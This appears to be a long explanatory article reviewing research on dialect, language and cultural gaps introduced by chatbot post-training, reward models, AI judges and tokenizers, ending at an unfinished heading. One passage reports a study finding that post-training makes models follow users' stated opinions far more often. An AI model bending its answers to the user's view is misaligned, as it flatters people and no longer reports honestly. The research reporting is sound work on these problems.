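Chatbots do not always reply in standard English. Kou and colleagues tested five commercial chatbots and found that they often used features of Nigerian Pidgin when a user wrote in it, with scores from 0.12 to 0.50. Their scores for African American English were never above 0.01.

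Preference training may also do little to remove prejudice against a dialect's speakers. *Aligning to What?* (2025) measures covert bias, in which a model associates African American English with worse traits or jobs, even in a text that doesn't mention race. Preference training caused no statistically significant change in most of these associations in a Mistral model, and those in Llama 3 were only slightly easier to change.

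### Languages in a supposedly English dataset

Ryan and colleagues tested models meant mainly for English speakers, yet post-training often helped in other languages too. The researchers used two tests in nine languages, including English. On one, a multiple-choice test of reading comprehension, post-training raised scores significantly in most languages and never lowered them significantly.

In the other test, the model had to find the answer to a question in a short passage. Two of the post-trained models, Tülu 2 and Starling, improved in most languages. A third, Zephyr, got significantly worse in six of the nine.

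The likely explanation is that Tülu's fine-tuning data contained more non-English text than its developers intended. The researchers ran language-detection software on the roughly 1.3 million texts in that data and found 51 languages, with 13.1 percent of the texts not in English. Most of the non-English texts came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT that users had shared. Zephyr's fine-tuning data was filtered more strictly and was 99.9 percent English. This filtering was meant to clean up the data, but it may have reduced Zephyr's ability in other languages.

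Even the less filtered data covered languages very unevenly. Tülu's data contained 33,091 texts in Spanish and 23,293 in Korean but only 71 in Bengali, about 0.005 percent of the total. Zephyr's contained no Bengali texts. After post-training, Bengali results on the passage test were 8.2 percent worse for Tülu, 9.7 percent worse for Zephyr and 12.7 percent worse for Llama 2 Chat, whose data Meta has not released.

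The shortage of examples is a plausible cause of the loss in Bengali, but the researchers compared finished models, so they couldn't vary the amount of Bengali while keeping everything else the same. Starling got only 0.8 percent worse in Bengali. Tülu improved in all nine languages on the reading comprehension test, so 71 Bengali examples were evidently not too few for every task. English still gained the most on that test, so Tülu's performance across languages became more unequal.

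### Grammar in 101 languages

Nine languages are too few to tell whether post-training generally favours languages with more text. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) tested models from six families in 101 languages. Its benchmark has 121,305 pairs of sentences that differ in a single word form, such as "The points system acts" and "The points system act". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50 percent.

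They sorted the languages into four groups by how much text each has in Common Crawl. The table shows the average accuracy of the largest model in each family before and after post-training. The last column gives the loss as a share of the accuracy above 50 percent.

| Text in Common Crawl | Languages | Before | After | Points lost | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
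| Over 100 billion tokens | 7 | 97.9% | 94.5% | 3.3 | 7% |
| 1 to 100 billion | 38 | 93.9% | 89.9% | 3.9 | 9% |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 20 | 83.2% | 79.0% | 4.2 | 13% |
| Up to 10 million | 36 | 65.3% | 62.5% | 2.8 | 18% |

The losses were similar in points, and the gap between the top and bottom groups narrowed slightly, from 32.5 to 32.0 points. But models had scored only 15.3 points above chance in the bottom group's languages, so losing 2.8 points removed 18 percent of that margin, compared with 7 percent in the top group.

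The second measure is more informative about lost knowledge, because a model that is guessing can't get much worse, but it is less reliable, because a small error in a low score becomes a large error in the percentage. Chen and Jumelet did not calculate individual proportional losses for languages in which models scored no better than chance before post-training. The bottom group also includes Gothic and other ancient languages, so its average is a poor guide to how well models serve living speakers.

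Post-training changed Gemma 4 31B's answers from right to wrong on 14.5 percent of all sentence pairs and from wrong to right on 2.9 percent. Of the pairs the pretrained model got right, the post-trained model got 8.0 percent wrong in the top group of languages and 25.4 percent in the bottom group.

One reason is that the pretrained model had often preferred the correct sentence by only a small margin in the languages with little text. But even at equal margins, the odds of losing a correct answer were 2.3 to 4.3 times higher in the bottom group than in the top group, depending on the model family. This is the study's best evidence that post-training does more damage in low-resource languages, though some of the difference may be due to chance. When a model is right only 65 percent of the time, many of its correct answers are lucky guesses, and a retrained model will get some of those wrong.

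The losses varied more between model families than between groups of languages. On average, Gemma 4 31B lost 30.9 percent of its above-chance accuracy, while TinyAya, a much smaller model that Cohere designed for many languages, lost 1.4 percent. Post-training therefore does not have to cause large losses, but the developers have not published enough about their methods to explain the difference.

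### Losses that come from the test format

Chen and Jumelet scored pretrained models on plain sentences but scored post-trained models on the same sentences inside a chat template. The template adds the markers that normally separate a user's message from the reply. Part of the measured loss may therefore come from the change in format rather than a loss of grammar.

The results in English make this plausible. Gemma 3 27B got 99.2 percent of the English pairs right before post-training, and its score fell by 3.0 percentage points afterwards. Gemma 4 31B began ranking "The points system act as a guide" above the correct version. Current chatbots rarely make such mistakes when they write in English, so a lower score on this test does not necessarily mean that users will see worse grammar.

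Other studies have had similar problems. When Ryan and colleagues gave the word-guessing game to a Qwen model, its scores fell after post-training because it had started explaining its guesses and exceeded the ten-token limit. With a chat template and a limit of 100 tokens, its scores rose after post-training, as the other models' had. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which describes training models to reason in Greek, most of the apparent forgetting also had other causes, including a change in answer format. One model family still scored 3.2 points lower in Greek after the researchers fixed the format.

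The format still matters, though, because people normally use these models as chatbots. If the chat template itself makes a model worse at Welsh grammar than it was on plain text, Welsh speakers may notice. Scoring both versions of the model in both formats would separate the two effects.

### Agreement with people in different countries

Ryan and colleagues also measured whether post-training changed whose opinions models reflect. They used 245 questions that pollsters had put to representative samples in seven countries. One question was whether drinking alcohol is morally acceptable. In the United States, 16 percent of people called it unacceptable, compared with 42 percent in China, 69 percent in Nigeria and 86 percent in Jordan.

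For each question, the researchers compared the probability a model gave each answer with the share of people who chose it. Perfect agreement would score 100 percent. The table shows how much more closely Llama 2 agreed with Americans than with people in three other countries, before and after post-training. A negative number means the model agreed more with people in the other country.

| Compared with | Before | After |
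|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

Before post-training, every model in the main experiment agreed more with Nigerians than with Americans. Post-training reversed this in every model. Agreement with Germans and Australians did not change significantly relative to agreement with Americans, so the models had moved towards the views of several richer Western countries, not just the United States.

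An additional check with two Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen and 01.AI's Yi, counts against the developers' nationality as the cause. Post-training did not bring either model closer to Chinese opinion relative to American opinion, and Yi moved further away. Yi had gone through only supervised fine-tuning, so the shift can happen without preference training. Chinese developers may have trained on some of the same public datasets as Western ones, or on answers written by Western models.

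These are gaps in preferences, and the shifts are only a few points. Multiple-choice surveys are also a limited guide to what a chatbot would write, since a model that tends to answer "morally acceptable" might still give a Jordanian user a balanced account of the debate. But the shifts went in the same direction across models with different training data and methods, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

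### Reward models and African American English

A reward model could widen gaps by scoring answers less accurately in some dialects or languages. Ryan and colleagues found that one reward model gave higher scores to answers that named Western countries. Researchers usually test reward models on pairs of answers where the better one is known, and count how often the model scores the better answer higher.

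In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) gave 17 reward models the same 1,843 comparisons in mainstream English and in African American English, which they call African American Language. All 17 were less accurate in African American English, by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

Some of the mistakes concerned safety. One reward model correctly gave a refusal the higher score when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it gave the higher score to an answer that included a number.

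A computer program produced the African American English versions by applying rules for grammar and pronunciation. Speakers of the dialect had approved the rules, but students who spoke it rated texts translated with the pronunciation rules only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness. In one translated answer, "upload" became "uploat". The reward models' scores may therefore partly reflect odd spelling rather than prejudice against the dialect.

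The results on real writing support this suspicion. All 17 models scored mainstream English texts clearly higher than machine-translated African American English versions of the same texts. The researchers then repeated the comparison with 2,365 texts that people had written or spoken in African American English, mostly tweets, and human-written mainstream versions. Six models scored the mainstream versions significantly higher, nine scored the African American English texts significantly higher, and two showed no clear difference.

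The human-written texts are also a weak test because they were not replies to anything. The reward models had to score them without a prompt, which developers do not train them to do. Neither test establishes how a reward model would judge a natural reply in the dialect. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) also found unstable preferences. Reward models scored isolated words found only in African American English higher than words found only in standard English, but they often penalised the dialect in complete pieces of reasoning, by an amount that depended on the task and the model.

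Mire and colleagues also found that all 17 reward models gave higher scores to replies in mainstream English, even when the prompt was in African American English. Training on such scores would push a chatbot towards mainstream English, which fits what Kou and colleagues observed in finished models. This result again depends on the machine-translated texts. Some speakers of African American English would also welcome replies in mainstream English. The drop in accuracy is a more serious concern, because no group benefits from a reward model that scores harmful answers as good ones.

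### Reward models in other languages and cultures

Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024), in *M-REWARDBENCH*, translated a similar set of comparisons into 23 languages and tested 25 reward models. All of them did worse on average than in English. Performance fell by an average of 3 percent for AI judges, and by more than 8 percent for conventional reward models and for models trained with DPO, whose probabilities can serve as scores.

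The best AI judge, GPT-4 Turbo, also varied little across languages, scoring from 81.9 percent in Persian to 85.2 percent in French. Tülu 2 13B, a model trained with DPO, ranged from 57.5 percent in Persian to 73.6 percent in German. When such a model provides the rewards in Persian, its choices are not much better than chance.

Reward models generally did better in languages with more resources, but some of the gap came from the translations. Using Google Translate instead of a weaker translation system raised scores by 1 to 3 percent. Native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish at first preferred the answer labeled as better only 80 to 87 percent of the time. After the researchers filtered and corrected the comparisons, agreement rose to between 94 and 98 percent. None of the benchmark's 23 languages has as little text available as Guarani or Fijian, so the benchmark leaves out the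 languages where reward models are probably weakest.

Translated comparisons are also valid only if a good answer in English is a good answer everywhere. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a benchmark that tests reward models' knowledge of particular cultures. Its 8,576 prompts concern ten cultures, each with its own language, and cover common knowledge, values, safety and idioms. A reward model has to pick the best of four answers, so guessing would score 25 percent.

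The best model, a large Qwen model acting as an AI judge, scored 76.5 percent. Reward models did best on safety and worst on values. English had no general advantage. The Qwen model scored 71.5 percent in English and 83.4 percent in German, although the questions differ by culture and may not be equally hard.

The low scores on values are hard to interpret. CARB takes its questions about values from the World Values Survey and treats one answer as the best for each culture. But people within a country disagree widely about these values, so a reward model that scores a different answer highest may still match the views of a large part of the population.

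In another experiment, the researchers either changed a fact about the culture in an answer or left the facts alone and changed something superficial, such as the wording, the language or the name of the culture. The scores of the best reward models depended mostly on the facts, while those of weaker ones depended more on superficial features. A chatbot trained with a weak reward model might learn to sound local without getting local customs right.

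The benchmark also helps predict how trained models behave. The researchers trained the same model with each of 17 reward models and tested the resulting models on questions about culture. CARB scores accounted for more than 60 percent of the variation between the trained models, while scores on Gureja and colleagues' translated comparisons accounted for less than 10 percent. This suggests that a developer can't rely on a translated English benchmark to choose a reward model for users in Thailand or Korea. The reward models also differed in many ways besides cultural awareness, so cultural awareness may not have caused the better results.

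### When English preferences work better

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, found that trying to improve reward models outside English by training them on comparisons in other languages can backfire. They used a translation model to convert 86,000 English comparisons into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They then trained separate reward models on each version and tested them in the four languages.

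In every case, reward models trained in English had higher average scores than models trained in the language of the test. The table shows the difference in percentage points when both started from Llama 3.2 3B.

| Language of the test | Average | Ordinary chat | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | +4.3 | +7.2 | +6.9 |
| Italian | +6.0 | +7.6 | +9.4 |
| Korean | +4.3 | +0.2 | +12.9 |
| Chinese | +4.6 | −14.0 | +26.7 |

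The researchers also used the reward models to train a larger Qwen model with DPO. An AI judge rated the results from the English reward model higher than those from the target-language reward model in Spanish, Italian and Korean, and equally high in Chinese.

They suggest that training in English disturbs a multilingual model's knowledge of languages the least. Translation errors would be a simpler explanation. The non-English reward models were trained on machine translations of the English data, so the experiment compares original text with translations. Much of the English advantage was in reasoning, a category that includes programming, and translation can easily damage computer code. Mire and colleagues removed programming questions from their test for that reason.

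The study therefore gives developers a good reason not to machine-translate English comparisons, at least for languages the model already knows well. It provides no evidence about Korean speakers' judgments of answers written in Korean. All four languages have plenty of text, and training on English comparisons might fail in Amharic or Quechua, because the pretrained model has much less knowledge of those languages to preserve.

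Two other studies differ on whether English is the better language for post-training. In *Got Compute, but No Data* (2025), which describes post-training a Finnish model, English preference data improved the model's ability to follow Finnish instructions slightly more than Finnish data did. Using both was only marginally better than using English alone. *Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025) reports the opposite for reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. Models trained in German averaged 71.5 percent across languages, compared with 62.7 percent for those trained in English. With supervised fine-tuning, the choice of language made almost no difference.

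English preferences seem to transfer best when people everywhere would agree on the better answer. An arithmetic mistake is wrong in any language, so an English-speaking labeller's judgment of it is useful in Korea too. In ordinary conversation, the better answer depends more on tone, politeness and local knowledge. The Chinese results fit this pattern, since the English-trained reward model was 14 points worse than the Chinese-trained one at judging ordinary chat. But the Chinese-trained model was trained on translated English preferences, so its advantage must come from handling the language better, not from reflecting what Chinese speakers want.

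## Does the bias come from labellers, the pretrained model or AI judges?

A performance gap in a finished chatbot can start in the pretraining corpus, the example answers or the labels. It can also start in the language model that the developer turns into a reward model, or in the optimiser, the method that adjusts the chatbot to earn higher rewards. Researchers can't tell which is responsible from the chatbot's answers alone. They have to change one and keep the rest the same.

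| Possible source | What to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining corpus | The text | The model's design and all post-training |
| Example answers | The fine-tuning data | The pretrained model and the preference training |
| Labels | The people who judge | The prompts, the answers and the starting models |
| Reward model's starting point | The language model it is built from | The comparisons and the training settings |
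| Optimiser | The training method | The starting model and the judgments |

Ali and colleagues tested the effect of labels by training the same models on different groups' ratings. Equivalent experiments on the pretraining corpus are rare because pretraining is expensive. Researchers usually apply the same post-training to several existing pretrained models instead. This can trace a bias to pretraining, but not to the corpus in particular, because the models also differ in design.

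*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) examined cognitive biases, the errors of judgment that psychologists study in people, by swapping the fine-tuning data of two pretrained models, OLMo and T5. Models built from the same pretrained model had more similar biases than models fine-tuned on the same data. The result was the same for Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B.

Other biases seem to come mostly from post-training. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) tested whether a hint in the prompt, such as the user's opinion, changes a model's answer. In four of five model families, the pretrained model followed such hints 0.2 to 4 percent as often as the post-trained one. The pretrained models contained a trace of the bias, and post-training made it three to five times stronger.

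Pretraining and post-training are not always separate. Alibaba used earlier chat models to filter the pretraining data for Qwen2.5 and to write some of it, so even the pretrained model had learned from the results of post-training.

### What reward models inherit

Developers usually build a reward model by training an existing language model on labellers' comparisons. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, investigated how much the original model's value biases persist after this training. They studied ten leading open reward models, four built from Google's Gemma 2 and six from Meta's Llama 3.

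One of their prompts was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work, some of the same researchers had a reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to this question. A model built from Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while one built from Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons.

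To test whether this pattern was general, the researchers used 54 versions of the question and a psychologists' list of words for two kinds of value. Agency concerns individual goals, such as success and ability, and communion concerns relationships, such as family and friendship. The Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever.

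The difference was moderate. On average, five of the Gemma models' ten highest-scoring words were for communion and none were for agency, compared with 3.7 and 2.3 for the Llama models. The ten models also differed in other ways, including size. Three of the four Gemma models had 27 billion parameters, while no Llama model had more than 8 billion.

The researchers therefore looked for the same difference in the language models themselves. In both the pretrained and chat versions, Llama 3.2 3B ranked agency words higher by probability, and Gemma 2 2B ranked communion words higher.

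They also worked out what reward would turn one model into the other. Because preference training raises or lowers an answer's odds according to its reward, the change in its probability reveals that reward. If a word has probability *p* in Gemma and *q* in Llama, the implied reward is proportional to ln(q / p), plus a constant. Very rare words can have huge ratios that make no practical difference, so the researchers gave more weight to words that at least one model was likely to use:

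score = ½ (p + q) · (ln q − ln p)

A word with a probability of 10 percent in Gemma and 50 percent in Llama would score 0.3 × ln 5, or about 0.48. Among more than 85,000 tokens that both models share, "Freedom" had the highest score (0.50), and "Love" had the lowest score apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of larger and smaller Llama 3 and Gemma 2 chat models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

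### Training away the difference

The strongest evidence that the starting model matters comes from reward models that Christian and colleagues trained from the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They used identical comparisons and settings for both. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two reward models narrowed early in training, then levelled off without closing. Training raised the Gemma model's scores for words such as "choice", and the Llama model's scores for words such as "families".

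The researchers then varied the number of comparisons from 13,000 to 106,000. More data reduced the gap, and closing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. The choice between two comparison datasets made little difference.

Even that much data did not always remove the differences between reward models. One built from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion more strongly than the Gemma model did, and still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still had a large gap between them after more than 630,000 comparisons. That team used a method designed to preserve the original model's ability to write, which may also have preserved its values.

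These experiments show that the starting model matters, but not which text in its corpus is responsible. Google's and Meta's own post-training could have contributed to the difference between the chat versions, although the pretrained versions already differed in the same way. The experiments also asked for one-word answers about the greatest thing in the world, which is unlike ordinary chatbot use. Few labellers are likely to have compared answers to such questions, so the original model's tendencies may persist there more than in requests for medical advice, for example.

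Still, the result means that two developers could hire the same perfectly representative pool of labellers and get reward models with different values because they started from different language models.

Differences between the pretrained models that reward models start from can't explain the biases that reward models share. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compared reward models' scores with the opinions of many demographic groups. How closely the scores matched people's opinions depended more on the reward model than on the group. But the models tended to favour the same groups, with a rank correlation of 0.67 on a set of American survey questions. Similar web text or similar labels could cause this, and comparing finished reward models can't separate the two causes.

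### Feedback from an AI judge

Many developers now get some or all of their comparisons from an AI judge. They give the judge a prompt, two or more answers and a description of what makes an answer good, and record which answer it picks. An AI judge is much cheaper than human labellers and can produce hundreds of thousands of comparisons. But any biases it has enter the training data as if they were people's preferences.

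Ryan and colleagues found that post-training widened gaps between English dialects and moved models towards American opinions. Three of the study's four main chat models (Tülu 2, Starling and Zephyr) learned from GPT-4's preferences, and only Llama 2 Chat learned from human labellers. An unrepresentative pool of labellers therefore can't be the direct cause of the gaps in the first three, because no human labellers judged their answers.

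Human labellers may still have influenced these models indirectly, since OpenAI used human feedback to train GPT-4. Much of the models' fine-tuning data also came from OpenAI's models. But Llama 2 Chat moved towards American opinions too, so the shift does not depend on using an AI judge.

An AI judge can also misrepresent people by favouring one kind of response far more consistently than they do. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), human readers compared pairs of stories and preferred the one by a reasoning model 55.2 percent of the time, while an AI judge preferred it 98.3 percent of the time. The same judge had agreed well with people on an earlier set of stories, so a developer who relied on that check would have missed the problem.

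If these percentages were the shares of choices for a single pair of answers, the usual formula for fitting a reward would give a reward difference of 0.21 from the readers' choices and 4.1 from the judge's. A reward fitted to the judge's choices would therefore overwhelmingly favour one answer where readers were almost evenly split, even before any optimiser amplified the preference.

### Whose views AI judges match

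Studies disagree about whether AI judges' ratings are closer to those of particular groups. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) compared four small Llama and Qwen models with people who had rated offensive comments. The researchers calculated how unusual each person's ratings were by the model's standard and summarised each person's results in three numbers. They summarised the model in the same way, using only the comments on which its rating matched nobody's. Then they counted how many members of each group were among the quarter of people most similar to the model.

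If a group's members were as similar to the model as other raters, 25 percent of them would be in that quarter. The figure was about 21 to 22 percent for men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa and 28 to 29 percent for women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. The African men were the largest group of raters, so a shortage of them in the sample does not explain the result. The researchers suggest that the models' pretraining corpora contain too little about what people in Sub-Saharan Africa find offensive, but they did not test this.

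The pattern was consistent only when the researchers summarised the models' behaviour on three other collections of comments, which these people had not rated. On the comments they had rated, the closest and most distant groups varied from model to model, and Llama 3.1 8B was closer than average to the young African men (27 percent). On the other three collections, the figures barely changed between models, and in one case two models had identical figures for all ten groups. The models may share a bias, as the researchers believe, or the three-number summary may be too crude to tell them apart.

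*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) found no substantial bias towards any group. The researchers collected 75,223 ratings of toxicity, offensiveness and politeness from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash, then checked how often these matched individual people's ratings. The estimated chance of agreement was between 46 and 55 percent for every group. The models agreed more with white people about offensiveness and politeness, but more with non-white people in one of the two toxicity datasets. Disagreement among the people was by far the best predictor of whether a model would agree with any one of them.

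The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Brown and colleagues divided people only by whether they were men, white or college-educated. Such broad groups could hide a poor match with young men from one region. But the study measured agreement directly, which makes its result easier to trust for the groups it examined.

A model can also have a modest bias on one task without having it in general. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (Schäfer, Combs and colleagues, 2024) used the same collection of offensiveness and politeness ratings as two of Brown and colleagues' four tests. On a five-point scale, GPT-4o's and Claude's ratings were 0.14 to 0.22 points further from Black people's than from white people's. For offensiveness, the distance also grew by about 0.01 points with each year of the rater's age, which would add up to roughly 0.4 points between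 the ages of 20 and 60. Neither gender nor occupation made a significant difference, and all demographic traits together explained little of the variation.

One way to try to correct such a bias is to tell the judge to answer as a member of a given group. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) found that this has little effect on average for instruction-tuned judges, and that it helps with some groups and hurts with others. The paper compared these judges with the pretrained versions of the same models and traced part of this unevenness to instruction tuning. Lai and colleagues, by contrast, proposed that the bias they found came from pretraining.

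### Higher scores in languages with less text

Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, found that AI judges and reward models tend to give higher scores to answers in languages with less text, even though models usually perform worse in those languages. They had four AI judges and four reward models score the same prompts and answers in 23 languages. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic answers got the highest scores, and English, French and Italian ones were among the lowest. For the AI judges, the difference was up to about half a point on a five-point scale. For the reward models, a language's average score had a rank correlation of −0.81 with its share of Common Crawl.

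Reward models are usually tested by comparing pairs of answers, which can't detect a bonus given to every answer in one language. If both Hindi answers in a pair get an extra half point, their ranking stays the same. The extra half point matters when a developer keeps every answer above a fixed score. With a single threshold for all languages, the share of answers accepted differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages.

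One prompt asked why free speech leads to hate speech, and the worse of the two answers accepted this premise. One reward model scored the English version of that answer −4.51, below the threshold, and the Ukrainian version 3.57, above it. The higher scores don't benefit Ukrainian speakers, because a safety filter that applied such a threshold would let through more harmful answers in Ukrainian than in English.

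Zhou and colleagues suspect that models are more lenient when they are less certain. Languages whose text was harder for the models to predict did get higher scores, but scores still differed by language after the researchers accounted for this. Within a single language, text that was harder to predict often got lower scores. The test is also weak evidence about the smallest languages, because "lower-resource" here includes Hindi and Ukrainian, which have vastly more text than Fijian.

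### Which reward biases reach the chatbot

A biased reward model does not necessarily produce a biased chatbot. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) show in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* that some biases cancel out during training and others don't. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in a person's race or gender, on subjects where this should not affect the answer, such as cooking instructions. They then took answers that mentioned neither race nor gender and had a reward model score each one under both prompts.

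The same answer scored higher on average when the prompt described a white person rather than a Black person, and a man rather than a woman. The size of the difference depended on which prompt the answer was originally written for.

| Score difference | Answers written for the white or male prompt | Answers written for the Black or female prompt | Constant | Tailoring bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
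| White prompt minus Black prompt | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Male prompt minus female prompt | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

The constant is the average of the two differences and applies to every answer. The tailoring bonus is the extra reward an answer gets under the prompt it was written for, and it equals half the gap between the two differences.

The constant has no effect on training with GRPO, the method used in this study. GRPO generates several answers to one prompt, subtracts their average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the standard deviation of the scores. If three answers score 1, 2 and 3, their distances from the average are −1, 0 and 1. Adding 0.24 to all three scores also raises the average by 0.24, so the distances stay the same. A constant also cancels in DPO, which compares answers to the same prompt. The usual way of fitting a reward model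 doesn't remove such a constant, because its formula for labellers' choices uses only the difference between two scores.

The tailoring bonus doesn't cancel out, because it raises the scores of some answers to a prompt more than others. If the reward model gives warmer answers a higher score when the prompt mentions a woman, those answers score above the average for that prompt, and training makes them more common. The chatbot gradually learns to answer men and women differently.

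Demir and colleagues first fine-tuned a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on 10,000 conversations that mentioned no people, so that it would start with as little bias as possible. At that point, the reward model scored answers written for one group about the same as answers written for the other, once the researchers had swapped words such as "he" and "she". After reinforcement learning with GRPO, the reward model gave clearly higher scores to answers written for the group named in the prompt. The chatbot became more helpful but treated the groups less equally in both yes-or-no decisions and written advice. Even a model trained with one of the paper's countermeasures suggested churches and community groups to a Black user who asked about saving money, but not to a white user.

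The experiment does not fully establish that the tailoring bonus caused the differences, because it did not compare the reward model with an otherwise identical one that lacked the bonus. But penalising the preference for tailored answers slowed the growth of the differences, which supports that explanation. The study used one reward model, and its prompts stated a person's race or gender outright, which most users don't do. The AI judges that rated the written advice agreed with one another only fairly well.

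The extra points for Hindi answers should mostly cancel in the same way if every answer to a Hindi prompt is in Hindi, but not if the chatbot could earn them by switching languages. Reward models' mistakes about which of two Hindi answers is better would not cancel either, because they change the ranking of answers to the same prompt.

Starling needs a different explanation. Ryan and colleagues took 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and filled in 181 countries as answers. On average, Starling's reward model ranked the United States second, behind Morocco. Its ranking closely matched how favourably Americans rated about 20 countries in a 2017 Gallup poll (a correlation of 0.93). Yet the Starling chatbot, which was trained with this reward model, did not show the same preferences. Its ranking of countries, based on how probable each answer was, resembled those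 of other models built from Mistral 7B, including ones never trained with this reward model.

Cancellation can't explain this, because the country is in the answer and not in the prompt. "Japan has the best flag" and "Iraq has the best flag" answer the same question, so a higher score for Japan would train the chatbot to favour Japan. Ryan and colleagues propose that the prompts used in preference training didn't include questions like these. If so, the reward model never scored the chatbot's answers to them, and training left the pretrained model's preferences in place.

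This explanation fits the evidence, but the researchers did not retrain any models to test it. The probability of an answer also depends on how common a country's name is, which could hide a small shift. A direct test would add country questions to the training prompts and repeat the training with the same reward model. If Ryan and colleagues are right, the chatbot would then start to favour the countries Americans like. A developer who broadens the training prompts to cover more of what people ask could therefore bring out a previously harmless bias, unless someone first checks the reward model on the new questions.

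## How does this differ from unequal access to computing power and AI services?

Someone may get little out of AI because models work badly in their language, or because they can't reach or afford a good model. Better training data solves only the first problem. Researchers can separate the two by keeping the model, its price, the device and the connection the same and changing only the user's language, dialect or group. Any difference in the quality of the answers is then unequal performance. Changing the model, price, device and connection while keeping the language the same shows how much access matters.

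The reading comprehension study by da Silva and Eicher comes close to this test, because it changed only the language of the passage. The test is harder to run for groups that share a language, because researchers have to let people from each group ask questions in their own words, and some groups may ask harder questions. The test rules out access as the cause of a gap, but it does not prove that training data is the cause.

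### Four combinations of access and quality

A Spanish speaker in Madrid with a fast connection and a subscription to one of the best models has both good access and good performance. In the translation test by Burkert and colleagues, GPT-5.5 at its high reasoning setting scored 0.87 in Spanish.

A Fijian speaker in Suva may have the same subscription and an equally fast connection, but the same model scored only 0.65 in Fijian. Cheaper subscriptions or faster broadband wouldn't change that score, though more Fijian text, better example answers and labellers who read Fijian might improve it. The speaker could also switch to English, if they know it well enough.

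A Spanish speaker in a Honduran village without reliable electricity may struggle to use AI at all, even though the models already work well in Spanish. More Spanish training data would do almost nothing for this person. Electricity, an internet connection and a cheap phone would help much more. According to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, nearly four billion people lack the electricity, connectivity or computing they need to use AI.

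A Fijian speaker on an outer island without an internet connection needs both a connection and a model that works well in Fijian. If a government paid only for the connection, the model would still be weak in Fijian. If few islanders then used AI, the government might wrongly conclude that they had no use for it.

### How tokenizers raise prices and delays

Training data can also affect access. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens before a model processes it. Developers usually build the tokenizer's vocabulary from a sample of text, and strings of characters that are common in the sample get their own tokens. If the sample is mostly English, a common English word may be one token while a common Khmer word is split into ten.

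Companies that sell access to models usually charge software developers by the token. Models also write one token at a time and can take in only a limited number at once. A language that needs more tokens is therefore slower and more expensive to use, even if the answers are just as good.

Burkert and colleagues measured this by sending 100 sentences in each language as a single message and dividing the number of characters by the number of tokens the provider counted. The table shows each language's tokens per character as a multiple of the English figure for the same tokenizer.

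| Tokenizer | German | Thai | Korean | Khmer | Tigrinya |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Gemini, Gemma) | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-5) | 1.1 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 8.4 |
| Anthropic (Claude 4.5, 4.6) | 1.4 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 6.2 |
| Anthropic (Claude 4.7, 4.8) | 1.5 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek (V3.1 to V4) | 1.3 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 8.7 |
| Mistral | 1.1 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 13.1 | 10.8 |

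Money that pays for 100 questions and answers in English would pay for about 45 of the same length in Khmer with Google's tokenizer, but only about 8 with Mistral's. Mistral's tokenizer uses nearly three tokens per Khmer character. This is close to the maximum, because computers normally store a Khmer character as three bytes and this kind of tokenizer never needs more than one token per byte.

The figures exaggerate the extra cost in some languages. The sentences were not translations of one another, and a Korean character carries more information than a Latin letter, so Korean text needs fewer characters for the same content. Comparing tokenizers within one language avoids this problem because every tokenizer received the same sentences. The same Khmer text takes roughly six times as many tokens with Mistral's tokenizer as with Google's.

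A language's token ratio to English can fall without the language becoming cheaper to use. Anthropic's newer tokenizer reduced the ratio for Khmer from 4.7 to 3.5 because English text now takes more tokens, while Khmer text takes about as many as before.

Tokenizers also complicate the test of unequal performance, because the same answer can take more tokens, and so cost more, in one language than in another. If a researcher limits every answer to 100 tokens, Khmer answers may stop halfway, and the model will seem less capable in Khmer even if it could have answered fully with more tokens.

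### Does splitting also make answers worse?

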